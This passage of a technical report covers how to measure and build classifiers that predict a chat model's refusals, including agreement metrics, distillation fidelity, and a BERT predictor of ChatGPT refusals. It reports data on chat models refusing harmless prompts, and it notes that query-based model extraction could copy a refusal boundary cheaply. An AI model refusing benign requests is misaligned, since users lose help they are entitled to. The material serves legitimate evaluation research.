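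Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also cause difficulty because they make z infinite. The loglinear correction, a common remedy, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total in each group. For the surrogate that never predicts a refusal, this correction gives a d′ of about 0.7 only because the groups differ in size, with 100 prompts refused by the target and 900 answered. Evaluators should therefore check the raw counts before interpreting a small d′.

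All these scores depend on the judge's definition of a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's agreement with its own predictions fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. Llama's stayed at about 80%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.2.

### Scores for predicted probabilities

Many surrogates output a probability of refusal, q(x), which an evaluator can compare directly with the target's p(x). A standard measure is the KL divergence, which Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, averaged over test inputs to compare students with teachers. For a choice between refusing and answering, the divergence on one prompt is

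KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, show with examples why probabilities matter. If two models put 51% and 49% on an outcome, their labels disagree although the models are almost identical. If they put 99% and 51% on it, their labels agree although the models differ greatly. The KL divergence is about 0.0008 in the first example and 0.62 in the second.

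The drawback of KL divergence is that it requires an estimate of p(x). With only one run per prompt, the evaluator can instead use log loss, which is −ln of the probability the surrogate gave to the outcome that occurred. On average, log loss equals the KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on the target's randomness. It therefore ranks surrogates in the same order as KL divergence, given enough prompts, but the target's randomness keeps even a perfect surrogate's log loss above zero, just as it limits agreement.

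Both measures penalize confident mistakes heavily. A surrogate that gives a probability of 0.001 to a refusal that occurs adds 6.9 to the total log loss, about as much as ten prompts on which it gave 50%. If it gives a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. One bad prediction can dominate the average, so an evaluator who sees a high value has to look at individual prompts to learn whether it comes from many small errors or one large one.

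Calibration is a weaker requirement. A calibrated surrogate is one whose probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the target refuses about 70% of the prompts to which the surrogate gives a probability of 0.7. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts predictions into bins of similar probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |refusal rate in bin b − average predicted probability in bin b|,

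where n_b is the number of prompts in the bin. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 prompts fall in a bin with an average prediction of 0.7 and that the target refuses 120 of them. The bin then adds 0.2 × |0.6 − 0.7| = 0.02 to the error.

A surrogate can be well calibrated without distinguishing the prompts the target refuses from the rest. If the target refuses 10% of prompts, a surrogate that outputs 0.1 for every prompt has an ECE of zero. Good separation doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Gondil had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and found an ECE of 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 0.216 for Llama, even though Llama's d′ was slightly higher. Llama's highest-confidence predictions were right only 76% of the time.

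These label-based and probability-based scores don't show that a surrogate reacts to the same words as its target. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing that separately.

### How much of the agreement is specific to the target

A surrogate and its target may agree just because both are good at recognising harmful requests. Two models that are each right on 90% of prompts, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Stanton and colleagues give an example of three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of a test set. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%. The middle model therefore looks like a better copy of the strongest than the weakest does, although neither was trained to copy it.

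One remedy is to change the chance term in kappa. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which measures whether two classifiers make mistakes on the same inputs more often than their accuracies alone would predict. With two labels, the classifiers make the same decision exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is the same as in ordinary kappa. The expected agreement differs because the evaluator computes it from the two accuracies instead of the two refusal rates.

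Suppose that, in the 1,000-prompt example, the target's decisions match the harm labels on 95% of prompts and the surrogate's match on 93%. The expected agreement is then 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 88.7%, and error consistency is (0.94 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887) = 0.47, well below the kappa of 0.63. Calculating error consistency requires harm labels, and people often disagree about harm on the prompts that matter most.

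A more serious limit of error consistency is that unrelated models make some of the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared which of their benign prompts different models refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused. Claude wasn't built to predict GPT-4.5, but if it were scored as a surrogate, these figures would be its recall and precision, and its F1 would be 0.72, higher than the surrogate's in the worked example.

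Much of that overlap is chance. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of the prompts, so a random selection would have had a precision above 50%. If its refusal rate was 55%, then given the overlap, the two models agreed on about 71% of prompts, with a kappa of about 0.42. Zhang and colleagues probably increased the overlap by keeping only prompts that at least one of four other models had refused. Still, this agreement is well above chance, even though the models come from competing companies and both should have answered every prompt. A surrogate could predict many of GPT-4.5's over-refusals by learning what chat models in general tend to refuse.

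Stanton and colleagues designed a control to test whether a student's agreement with its teacher reflects anything particular to that teacher. They train one student on the teacher of interest and another, by the same procedure, on an independent teacher, then measure how closely each student matches the teacher of interest. If both match it equally well, the first student's agreement comes from what any good student would learn.

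For refusals, an evaluator would collect replies to the same training prompts from the target and from an unrelated chat model, then train a separate surrogate on each model's replies. Suppose the target's surrogate agrees with the target on 94% of test prompts, and the control surrogate, trained on the unrelated model, agrees with the target on 91%. Only three points of the agreement come from having studied the target. Those three points are what matter to an auditor who wants to describe one company's policy, while someone who only needs a cheap filter can go by the full 94%, because the source of the agreement doesn't affect how well the filter works.

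The result depends on the choice of control model. A control from the same company as the target may share its training data and written rules, and may therefore match it closely, which makes the surrogate look less specific than it is. A control that refuses much more or much less often than the target makes the surrogate look more specific than it is, because the difference in refusal rates alone will make the control's surrogate disagree with the target. Evaluators can reduce the effect of different refusal rates by setting the thresholds so that both surrogates predict the same number of refusals.

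Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, use two controls. One is a model trained without the teacher, starting from the teacher's initial weights but seeing the data in a different order. The other is a student whose "teacher" gives every class the same probability. They conclude that a student has learned from its teacher only if it matches the teacher significantly better than both controls do. A comparable control for refusals would be a classifier trained on harm labels, with no data from the target.

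They also measure agreement separately on the cases the teacher gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The same split works for refusals. On prompts where the target errs, such as harmless requests that it refuses, a perfect judge of harm never agrees with it, so a surrogate's agreement there can't come from judging harm correctly. Combined with Stanton's control, the split shows whether the surrogate has learned this target's mistakes or mistakes common to chat models.

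### Sampling error

A test on a finite set of prompts gives only an estimate of fidelity. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. Let a be the true agreement over all the prompts of interest and â the agreement on n independently drawn test prompts. Then, for any margin t,

P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40/(2n)). The margin is 4.3 percentage points either way with 1,000 prompts and 19.2 points with 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

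The inequality holds for a surrogate of any size and any true level of agreement, as long as the surrogate was fixed before the test. If an evaluator tries 20 surrogates on the same 1,000 prompts and reports the best, the margin that covers all 20 at once is 5.8 points. The margin applies only to agreement on prompts like those in the test.

Hoeffding's margin is usually wider than necessary because it assumes so little. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the standard error based on the central limit theorem, which gives a margin of about 1.5 points for 94% agreement on 1,000 prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept this method for test sets with thousands of questions but warn against it for small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a surrogate agrees with the target on every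 prompt, the method gives a margin of zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If a surrogate matches the target on 940 of 1,000 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 92.4% to 95.3%. For 47 of 50, which is also 94%, it runs from 83.8% to 97.9%, and for 20 of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%.

A score's uncertainty depends on the number of prompts used to calculate it, which can be much smaller than the test set. Recall in the worked example is calculated from the 100 prompts that the target refused, so its Wilson interval runs from 50% to 69%. Rewordings of a prompt are not fully independent test cases, because a model that misjudges one wording will probably misjudge the others. Gondil's 900 predictions per model, for example, came from 300 requests.

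Kappa, F1 and d′ are not simple averages over prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test results, with replacement, recompute kappa, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the values gives the interval. In their simulations, it was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. With a test set of that size, an evaluator could not reliably tell a surrogate with a kappa of 0.63 from one with 0.55.

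### Why borderline prompts need their own sample

A random sample contains few borderline prompts. If they make up 5% of the traffic, 1,000 random prompts will include about 50, and the margin of error on those 50 is 19 points. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 20,000 random prompts.

The overall score can hide large differences in agreement on borderline prompts. Suppose about 5% of the test prompts are borderline, and two surrogates both match the target's majority decision on 97% of the clear ones. On the borderline prompts, one surrogate matches it 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and the other 80%. Their overall scores are 94.7% and 96.2%, a difference of 1.5 points, which is well inside Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 prompts.

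The more efficient approach is to collect borderline prompts deliberately, measure agreement on them separately, and weight the results by how common each kind of prompt is. If 5% of prompts are borderline, overall agreement is 0.95 times agreement on clear prompts plus 0.05 times agreement on borderline ones.

Finding borderline prompts takes more than a few runs per prompt. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, and concluded that models are rarely undecided. But with three wordings per request, the refusal rate for most requests could only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so the test had little chance of finding any in that range.

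Running each prompt only a few times can also make clear prompts look borderline. Suppose that 5% of prompts have a p(x) of 0.5 and the rest have a p(x) of 0.01 or 0.99. If an evaluator runs each prompt five times and keeps those with mixed results, about half of the prompts kept will be clear ones that produced one unusual reply. Running each prompt ten times and keeping only those with at least two refusals and two answers raises the share of borderline prompts among those kept to about 92%. The evaluator should then label the selected prompts from fresh runs, because the runs used for selection overstate how evenly the target's decisions are split.

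## How closely a student can match its teacher

Most measurements of how well a small model can match a large one come from research on distillation and model extraction. In distillation terms, the surrogate is the student and the target model is the teacher. Many of the reasons students fall short also apply to refusals, but the percentages do not carry over, because most of the experiments concern images, reasoning problems or general text.

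### The distillation objective

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label and then converts the scores into probabilities. For label j with logit z_j, the probability is

P_j = e^(z_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(z_k/τ),

where τ is a temperature, like the one that controls how randomly a chat model picks its tokens. Suppose a teacher gives a photo logits of 5 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". At τ = 1 the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, and at τ = 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The higher temperature makes it easier for a student to learn that the teacher finds the photo more like a wolf than a car. Researchers call these probabilities soft labels. A hard label gives only the top answer, "dog".

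In the standard method, the student minimises

L = −τ² Σ_j P_j ln Q_j,

averaged over the training inputs, where P_j is the teacher's probability and Q_j the student's, both at temperature τ. The factor τ² keeps the training updates about the same size at different temperatures. For a given τ, minimising this loss also minimises the KL divergence between teacher and student.

Developers often also train the student to match the true labels. Stanton and colleagues left this out of their main experiments because they wanted the closest possible copy. When they included it for students of a single network, the students became more accurate but agreed with the teacher no more often. The equivalent for refusals would be to add harm labels to the surrogate's training data, which would probably make the surrogate better at judging harm but no better at reproducing the large model's refusals.

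### What a bare refusal leaves out

A refusal surrogate has only two labels. If the teacher refuses with probability p and the surrogate predicts q, the loss at temperature τ = 1 is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Raising the temperature only moves the teacher's probability towards one half, so that 0.99 at τ = 1 becomes 0.76 at τ = 4. It can't reveal the relative probabilities of wrong answers, because there is only one wrong answer.

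Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, explain that distillation is less efficient when there are few possible labels, because the teacher's probabilities then reveal less about how it generalises. They sorted photos of ten kinds of object into two arbitrary groups of five kinds and trained students to tell the groups apart. A student trained on the two group labels classified 89.1% of test photos correctly, and ordinary distillation raised this to 90.1%. A student trained on all ten original labels reached 91.3%. The researchers then had the teacher divide each group into five subclasses of its own. A student trained to match the teacher's subclass probabilities reached 91.4%, although neither model had seen the ten original labels.

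Although these figures measure accuracy, they suggest a way to learn more from each of a chat model's replies. An auditor cannot retrain the target to invent subclasses, but a judge could label each refusal by type, such as a bare apology, a legal warning or an offer of safer help. The surrogate could learn from these finer labels even if its owner only needs to know whether the target will refuse. A builder with access to the target's internals could look for subclasses there. *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (2024) describes a way to do this without retraining the teacher, and the method beat the other distillation methods in the paper's tests on two-label datasets.

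How the builder obtains each label also matters. Suppose the target refuses one prompt with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.99. If the surrogate trains on majority decisions, both prompts get the same label and the difference is lost. Labels from a single run of each prompt are noisier, but averaged over many prompts they give the same loss as the true probabilities. The surrogate can therefore learn from them that the target refuses some kinds of prompt more consistently than others.

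### Why students fail to match their teachers

In many of their 2021 experiments, Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits with a small network, the student agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time once it had enough examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, students with the same 56-layer design as their teacher agreed with it less than 80% of the time, even with 50,000 extra synthetic training images.

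Because the architectures were identical, a lack of capacity was already an unlikely explanation. When the researchers doubled the student's depth to test this, agreement rose by only two or three points. Networks of a different design reached at most 85% agreement.

They then tested whether the student had seen too few images to learn how the teacher would treat new ones. They tried many ways of adding variety, such as rotating images, changing their colours and blending pairs of them. The best of these reached 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks, while ordinary crops and flips reached 84.5% at the same temperature. Random noise and unrelated images lowered agreement. They also tested whether reusing the teacher's training images lowered agreement. Fresh images gave slightly higher agreement, but the best result was still about 85%.

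The remaining possible cause was optimisation, the process that adjusts the student's weights. To test this, the researchers measured agreement on the training images, where a student should be able to match its teacher if training works as intended. A 20-layer student agreed with its 20-layer teacher on 79% of these images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000, which is far more passes than usual.

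To test whether a student could match its teacher more closely, Stanton and colleagues started some students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the students still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting students from the teacher's own initial random weights made no difference. They concluded that a perfect solution exists but that ordinary training rarely finds it.

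That remedy doesn't work for a small surrogate, which has a different shape from its target and so cannot start near the target's weights. A probe partly avoids this problem because it uses the target's activations instead of learning the same computations from scratch.

Some of the students' agreement with their teacher had little to do with that particular teacher. Control students trained to imitate an unrelated teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as students trained to imitate it.

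### The 93.4% result and randomness in training

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much chance affects a copy. The clothing-image copies that matched the original on 93.4% of test images were trained on the same images with the same settings as the original. Training still varies because the starting weights and the order of examples are random, and because of rounding differences like those that make a chat model's replies vary at temperature 0. Each difference changes the weights slightly, and later updates build on that change. Two networks can therefore learn the task equally well but have different boundaries.

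When the researchers also gave the copies the original's starting weights and order of training examples, agreement rose only to 93.7%. On images altered to fool the original, agreement rose from 67.1% to 73.6%. The easiest images to match were the most typical examples of their category.

The 93.4% that Foerster and colleagues cite as the copies' highest fidelity is Jagielski and colleagues' result for one dataset, on which the networks were right about 90% of the time. In another experiment in the same paper, Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photos that was 97.4% accurate, and reached 97.6% agreement using its answers to only 4,000 images. Agreement tends to be higher on easy tasks because both models get most inputs right.

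In that experiment, copies trained on only 250 answers from the original reached 96.4% agreement when they also learned from a large pool of unlabelled images, using a method called MixMatch that guesses labels for them during training. Copies trained on 4,000 answers without unlabelled images reached 94.7%. A similar approach could reduce the number of paid queries needed to copy a refusal boundary, since prompts are also cheap to collect while the target's replies cost money. It may work less well for prompts, however, because MixMatch relies partly on altering images in ways that leave the correct label unchanged, and even a slight rewording of a prompt can change whether the target refuses.

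An auditor can estimate the effect of chance in training by training two surrogates on the same data with different random seeds. Wherever their yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one of them is wrong about the target's decision. If they differ on 6% of prompts, their average error must be at least 3%, which the auditor can calculate without querying the target again. The true error may be much higher, because both surrogates can make the same mistake.

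### How much more data helps

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data from a small fraction of what the teacher had seen to 20 times as much. At the upper end, the student's agreement with the teacher was about the same on new images as on training images. Each fourfold increase in data roughly halved the gap between the two. But both settled below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. The researchers warn that they had not tuned the training settings in this experiment, so better training might raise the limit.

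If refusals follow the same pattern, a surrogate's builder can use the gap between agreement on training prompts and agreement on new ones to decide whether to collect more data. If a surrogate agrees with the target on 97% of its training prompts and 89% of new ones, quadrupling the data might cut the gap from eight points to four. If the figures are 90% and 89%, more prompts of the same kind will hardly help. The builder would then do better to try a different model or training method, or to check how much of the shortfall comes from the target's own randomness.

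Distillation helped most when data was scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, students trained on true labels classified 35% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for students trained on the teacher's probabilities. With all the data, the advantage was two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the advantage with a tenth of the data was only six points. When the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) with hard labels, the gains fell. A refusal surrogate should benefit less, since a two-way decision has no similarities between wrong answers to learn from.

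Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that students whose agreement with the teacher rose more gained more accuracy. Stanton and colleagues had found that the most faithful students were not always the most accurate. These results are compatible because imitation helps a student most when it has too little data to learn the task well by itself. Someone building a surrogate cares about agreement, and should choose settings that increase it even if they don't give the best accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, for example, higher temperatures made students more accurate but lowered their agreement with the teacher on the training images.

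Results from particle physics are more encouraging. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares students trained with and without a teacher to identify which kind of particle produced a spray of debris. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher in all 30 pairs of models, by more than half on average. It removed many more mistakes than it added, but the students also picked up some of the teacher's errors, including in cases where a student without a teacher did better. Copying those errors would be useful in a surrogate, since it is meant to reproduce the teacher's behavior, including its mistakes.

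### Good performance and close agreement in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether language-model students that perform better also match their teachers more closely. They trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the outputs of larger models from the same families and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The smallest Qwen student gained about ten percentage points on maths problems, while the largest gained almost nothing.

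A student's performance did not reliably predict how often it gave the teacher's answer. The two had no statistically significant correlation on four of the six maths tests and all eight commonsense tests. On the other two maths tests the correlation was negative, so better students agreed with their teachers less. Agreement also tended to fall as students got larger. Small students matched a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 94.5% of problems in one simple arithmetic test.

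Someone choosing a base model for a surrogate therefore has to measure each candidate's agreement with the target directly, because the most capable candidate may not be the most faithful. The result probably carries over to refusals, because a more capable student is more able to depart from its teacher. For instance, a strong chat model may recognise that a suspicious-sounding question is harmless, whereas the target would refuse it.

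The students' performance was even less closely related to how well their written reasoning matched the teacher's. Ramesh and colleagues measured the word overlap between student and teacher reasoning and found no significant correlation with performance on any test. A smaller chat model might likewise refuse the same prompts as the target but give different reasons, which would mislead an auditor who reads its replies as evidence of the target's policy.

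*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should treat distillation as lossy and not take a student's retained test scores as proof of success. It includes refusal behaviour among the properties that need separate tests.

### How the teacher's uncertainty changes

A student can reproduce a teacher's answers without reproducing its uncertainty. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that training on the KL objective passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration. A student that reached a KL divergence of zero would copy the teacher's confidence exactly, including any overconfidence, but in practice students don't reach zero. In Stanton's experiments with multi-network teachers, the student that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated.

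With language models, the usual training method adds its own distortion. Developers typically collect only one of the many replies the teacher could give to each prompt. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) used biomedical questions to distill GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into ten students. The students' replies varied less than the teacher's. A student trained this way might become too certain about borderline prompts, because it sees only a refusal or only an answer for each one.

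Training on five replies per prompt instead of one slightly improved the correspondence between the teacher's variability and the student's, from 0.07 to 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. A student fine-tuned directly, without distillation, scored 0.15. Distillation also did not always reduce variability. In another experiment, 20 students with identical training replies and starting weights varied slightly more than the teacher.

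Small classifiers preserved their teacher's uncertainty much better. Cui and Pei trained simple models on images of handwritten digits, using only the teacher's top label for each image, and the students' average uncertainty stayed close to the teacher's. They saw the same pattern on four other datasets. This is promising for prompt classifiers, but the comparison used averages over groups of test examples, so a surrogate could be uncertain about as many prompts as its teacher without being uncertain about the same ones.

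Cui and Pei also proved that, in linear regression, averaging the replies from k runs of each input divides the noise in the student's predictions by k. But if the total number of runs is fixed, k runs per prompt leaves only 1/k as many prompts, and the two effects cancel. A builder with 10,000 runs will usually learn more from 10,000 different prompts than from 1,000 prompts run ten times each, because they cover more kinds of request. Repeated runs are more valuable in the test set than in training.

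Some of the teacher's uncertainty may be impossible to predict from the student's input. The student in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a representation of the prompt to predict how much a language model's answers will vary. For Qwen3-4B, the predicted ranking of 1,000 trivia questions by this variation had almost no correlation with the actual ranking. The paper suggests that the representation lacked the necessary information, in which case more training would not have helped. A refusal surrogate could have the same limit, and its builder would then need to change the input, not just add data.

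### Small models that predict large ones at chance accuracy

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that a small language model can be used to predict how a change in training data will affect a larger one, even when the small model performs no better than guessing. They trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten datasets, and the small models took 175 times less compute. They measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives the correct text a high probability. Datasets that lowered the small model's loss on a test generally lowered the large model's loss too.

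This held on two multiple-choice tests where small models did no better than chance. A model can rank a wrong answer first every time while the probability it gives to the right answer still changes with the training data. But the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were much less reliable on two question-answering tests. The correlation for individual test items was high on most of one benchmark but weaker on another.

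The correlation is across training datasets, not across prompts, so it doesn't show that small models can predict which prompts a large one will refuse. Suppose a developer trains small and large models on three mixtures of safety data and measures how often each model refuses one particular prompt. The small models refuse it 5%, 10% and 15% of the time, and the large ones 60%, 75% and 90%. The correlation is perfect, yet with every mixture the small model usually complies and the large one usually refuses. A developer could use such small models to compare mixtures before an expensive training run, but an outside auditor couldn't use them to learn which prompts a finished target refuses.

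### Fidelity when the output is a single decision

Having only two labels, as with refusals, evidently does not guarantee that a student will match its teacher closely, although it leaves fewer ways to disagree than the 100 labels of CIFAR-100. In the closest test in Stanton's work, models classified film reviews as positive or negative. A student agreed with a single teacher of the same design on 86.5% of reviews, and with an ensemble of five teachers on 90.8%. If the two labels were equally common, 86.5% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.73.

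Those networks were trained only on the reviews, whereas a refusal surrogate today usually starts from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, so it should need fewer examples to recognise the request in a prompt. How closely it matches the teacher still depends partly on chance. When Cui and Pei slightly perturbed the weights of their pretrained students before distillation, the students agreed less with the teacher and differed more from one another.

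The teachers in the image and film-review experiments also gave fixed outputs, unlike a chat model. In the earlier example, a tenth of the prompts had a p(x) of 0.5, and the agreement ceiling was 94.1%. If a surrogate matches the target's majority decision on 93.4% of all prompts and its errors are spread evenly, it will agree with a single run of the target about 88% of the time. If its errors all fall on the prompts with a p(x) of 0.5, it will still reach 94.1% agreement, because either prediction is right half the time on those prompts.

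## Classifiers trained on a model's refusals

Few researchers have trained a surrogate directly on a chat model's refusals. The surrogates' reported agreement with that model ranges from about 76% to more than 95%, but the highest figures come from prompts that are easy to classify, so the figures alone don't show which kind of surrogate works best.

### Predicting ChatGPT's refusals from the question

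In their 2023 experiment, Reuter and Schulze built both the surrogate and the judge from BERT, a small language model from Google. The judge, which labelled ChatGPT's replies to the 10,000 Quora questions used for training, matched human labels on 96.5% of replies. They tested the surrogate on 985 other Quora questions, and its predictions matched 75.9% of their hand labels for ChatGPT's replies. This figure, which they call accuracy, measures agreement with ChatGPT.

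A surrogate that always predicted an answer would have scored only about seven points lower than the trained one. The test questions came from a sample of 400 that Quora classed as sincere and 600 that it classed as insincere, meaning that the asker wanted to shock, offend or state an opinion. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, so always predicting an answer would be right on 0.93 × 400 + 0.53 × 600 = 690 of the 1,000 questions, or 69%. The trained surrogate would make a little over a fifth fewer errors than this rule. If it predicted refusals about as often as ChatGPT refused, its kappa was about 0.44.

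A surrogate would not have gained accuracy by predicting a refusal for every insincere question. It would have been right only 65% of the time, because ChatGPT answered more than half of those questions. The seven-point gain must therefore come from something else in the questions.

The refusals that the surrogate had to predict also took several forms. Reuter and Schulze hand-labelled 646 replies as refusals in total, of which 346 were plain rejections. In another 215, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question, and in 61 it contradicted something the prompt took for granted. The rest gave an answer and disavowed it, or offered ethical advice. Counting only plain rejections as refusals would classify nearly half of these replies as answers, and might make refusals easier or harder to predict.

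### How much label noise matters

Reuter and Schulze warn that any mistake by the judge makes it harder for the surrogate to learn. Random mistakes at a rate of 3.5% should do little damage, however. Suppose the judge mislabels refusals and answers at the same rate e, whatever the prompt. If the target refuses a prompt with probability p, the judge labels its reply a refusal with probability

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so that p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

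The probability that a prompt is labeled a refusal therefore crosses one half at the same prompts as the probability that the target refuses. With e = 0.035, each prompt's distance from one half shrinks by 7%, so the surrogate needs slightly more examples to find the same boundary.

The judge may have made more mistakes on the Quora replies than its overall score suggests. Of the 1,706 hand-labelled replies, 700 came from eight templates about US political figures. Most of these templates were requests for a poem, which is easy to tell apart from a refusal.

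One-sided mistakes are much more damaging. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* defended string matching, but *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that, in a set of 50 replies to harmful requests, a phrase list recognised every answer but only 36% of the refusals, for an overall score of 68%. If such a list missed refusals at random, even a prompt that the target always refused would be labelled as refused only 36% of the time. A surrogate trained on those labels with a cutoff of one half would then predict that the target answers every prompt. In practice, the misses depend on how the target words its refusals, so the surrogate would more likely learn to predict one style of refusal and overlook the others.

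In the same comparison, a guard model, which is a classifier built for safety checks, recognised 88% of the answers and 84% of the refusals. If its errors are random at those rates, it labels half of the replies to a prompt as refusals when the target refuses about 53% of the time, so the boundary hardly moves. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that two chat models acting as judges also labelled replies consistently, agreeing on 95.2% of them (kappa 0.90), excluding replies that the second judge failed to label for safety reasons.

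Mistakes in the test labels can make a surrogate look worse than it is. Reuter and Schulze suggest having several people label replies to reduce the effect of personal bias. In Joad and colleagues' check on XSTest, pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies. If 5% of the hand labels in the ChatGPT test were wrong at random, the surrogate's true agreement would be (0.759 − 0.05)/0.9, or about 79%. These errors would account for about three of the 24 points between the surrogate's measured agreement and perfect agreement.

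ChatGPT's randomness accounts for some of the remaining errors. Reuter and Schulze expected it to limit how well any surrogate could predict refusals, but doubted that theirs had reached that limit. They could not check because they had not sent ChatGPT each question several times. They proposed doing so in later work and training a surrogate to predict the probability of refusal.

### What the surrogate learned from single words

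Reuter and Schulze also trained two simpler surrogates that used only the words and short phrases in a question. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each phrase, matched 73.9% of the test labels, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, matched 72.2%. They had expected BERT to do much better, because replacing one name in a prompt can change whether ChatGPT refuses. A model that represents Joe Biden as more similar to Barack Obama than to Donald Trump should have an advantage with such prompts.

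BERT classified only about 20 more of the 985 test questions correctly than logistic regression did. The 95% margin of error on BERT's score alone is about 2.7 points, so this two-point difference could be due to chance. BERT's lead was about six points at recognising refusals in ChatGPT's replies. Individual words and phrases evidently carried most of what the surrogates learned about the questions.

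The strongest signs of refusal included the names of groups and negative adjectives such as "stupid", while "what are" pointed towards an answer. For a question such as "What are the main beliefs of Muslims?", "Muslims" therefore counts towards refusal and "what are" counts against it. This approach works for many questions because people who mention a group in Quora's list of insincere questions are often attacking it. It fails when someone asks a neutral question in the same vocabulary, or makes an offensive generalisation without the usual words.

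Training prompts can give a surrogate misleading cues. Reuter and Schulze kept their political templates out of the surrogate's training data because words such as "murdering" and "statue" appeared in so many of the prompts. A surrogate trained on them might have learned to associate the word "statue" with refusal or compliance in general, when the pattern came from a handful of sentences the researchers had written.

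### A newer prompt classifier

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent surrogate of the same type in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. Their classifier, also based on BERT, reads only the prompt and outputs a probability of refusal. It was trained on the decisions of DeepSeek-V3 and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the smaller model's reasoning switched off. GPT-5 wrote the roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless requests used for training. Both teacher models always chose their most likely next token, so randomness added little noise to the labels.

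Chen and colleagues used the classifier's probabilities to teach reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. They state that the classifier generalises to new prompts, but they don't report how often it matches its teachers' decisions on prompts it was not trained on, so its fidelity is unknown.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the classifier learned something useful. When Chen and colleagues trained a reasoning model without the classifier's probabilities, it failed to refuse 53.6% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 18.8% when they trained it with them. But a classifier that had only learned to recognise harmful requests could have produced the same improvement.

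The study also shows how much a surrogate's accuracy depends on the target's settings. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 70.9% of the harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark with reasoning on, but only 3.1% with reasoning off. A surrogate that perfectly reproduced the model's decisions with reasoning off would therefore match its decisions with reasoning on for at most 32% of those requests.

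### How to fit a probe

A probe starts from the target's activations instead of the words of the prompt. Fitting one takes four steps:

1. Send prompts to the target and have a judge label each reply, with y = 1 for a refusal and y = 0 for an answer.
2. Record the target's activations at one layer as it processes the last token of each prompt, before it writes anything. These form a list of numbers, h.
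3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that bring the predicted probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) as close as possible to the labels. Training usually does this by minimising log loss.
4. Use held-out prompts to choose the layer and the threshold for predicting a refusal, then measure agreement on a further set.

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the predicted probability of refusal would be 82%. The probe is called linear because the prompts it assigns a probability of exactly 50% lie on a flat surface in the space of activations.

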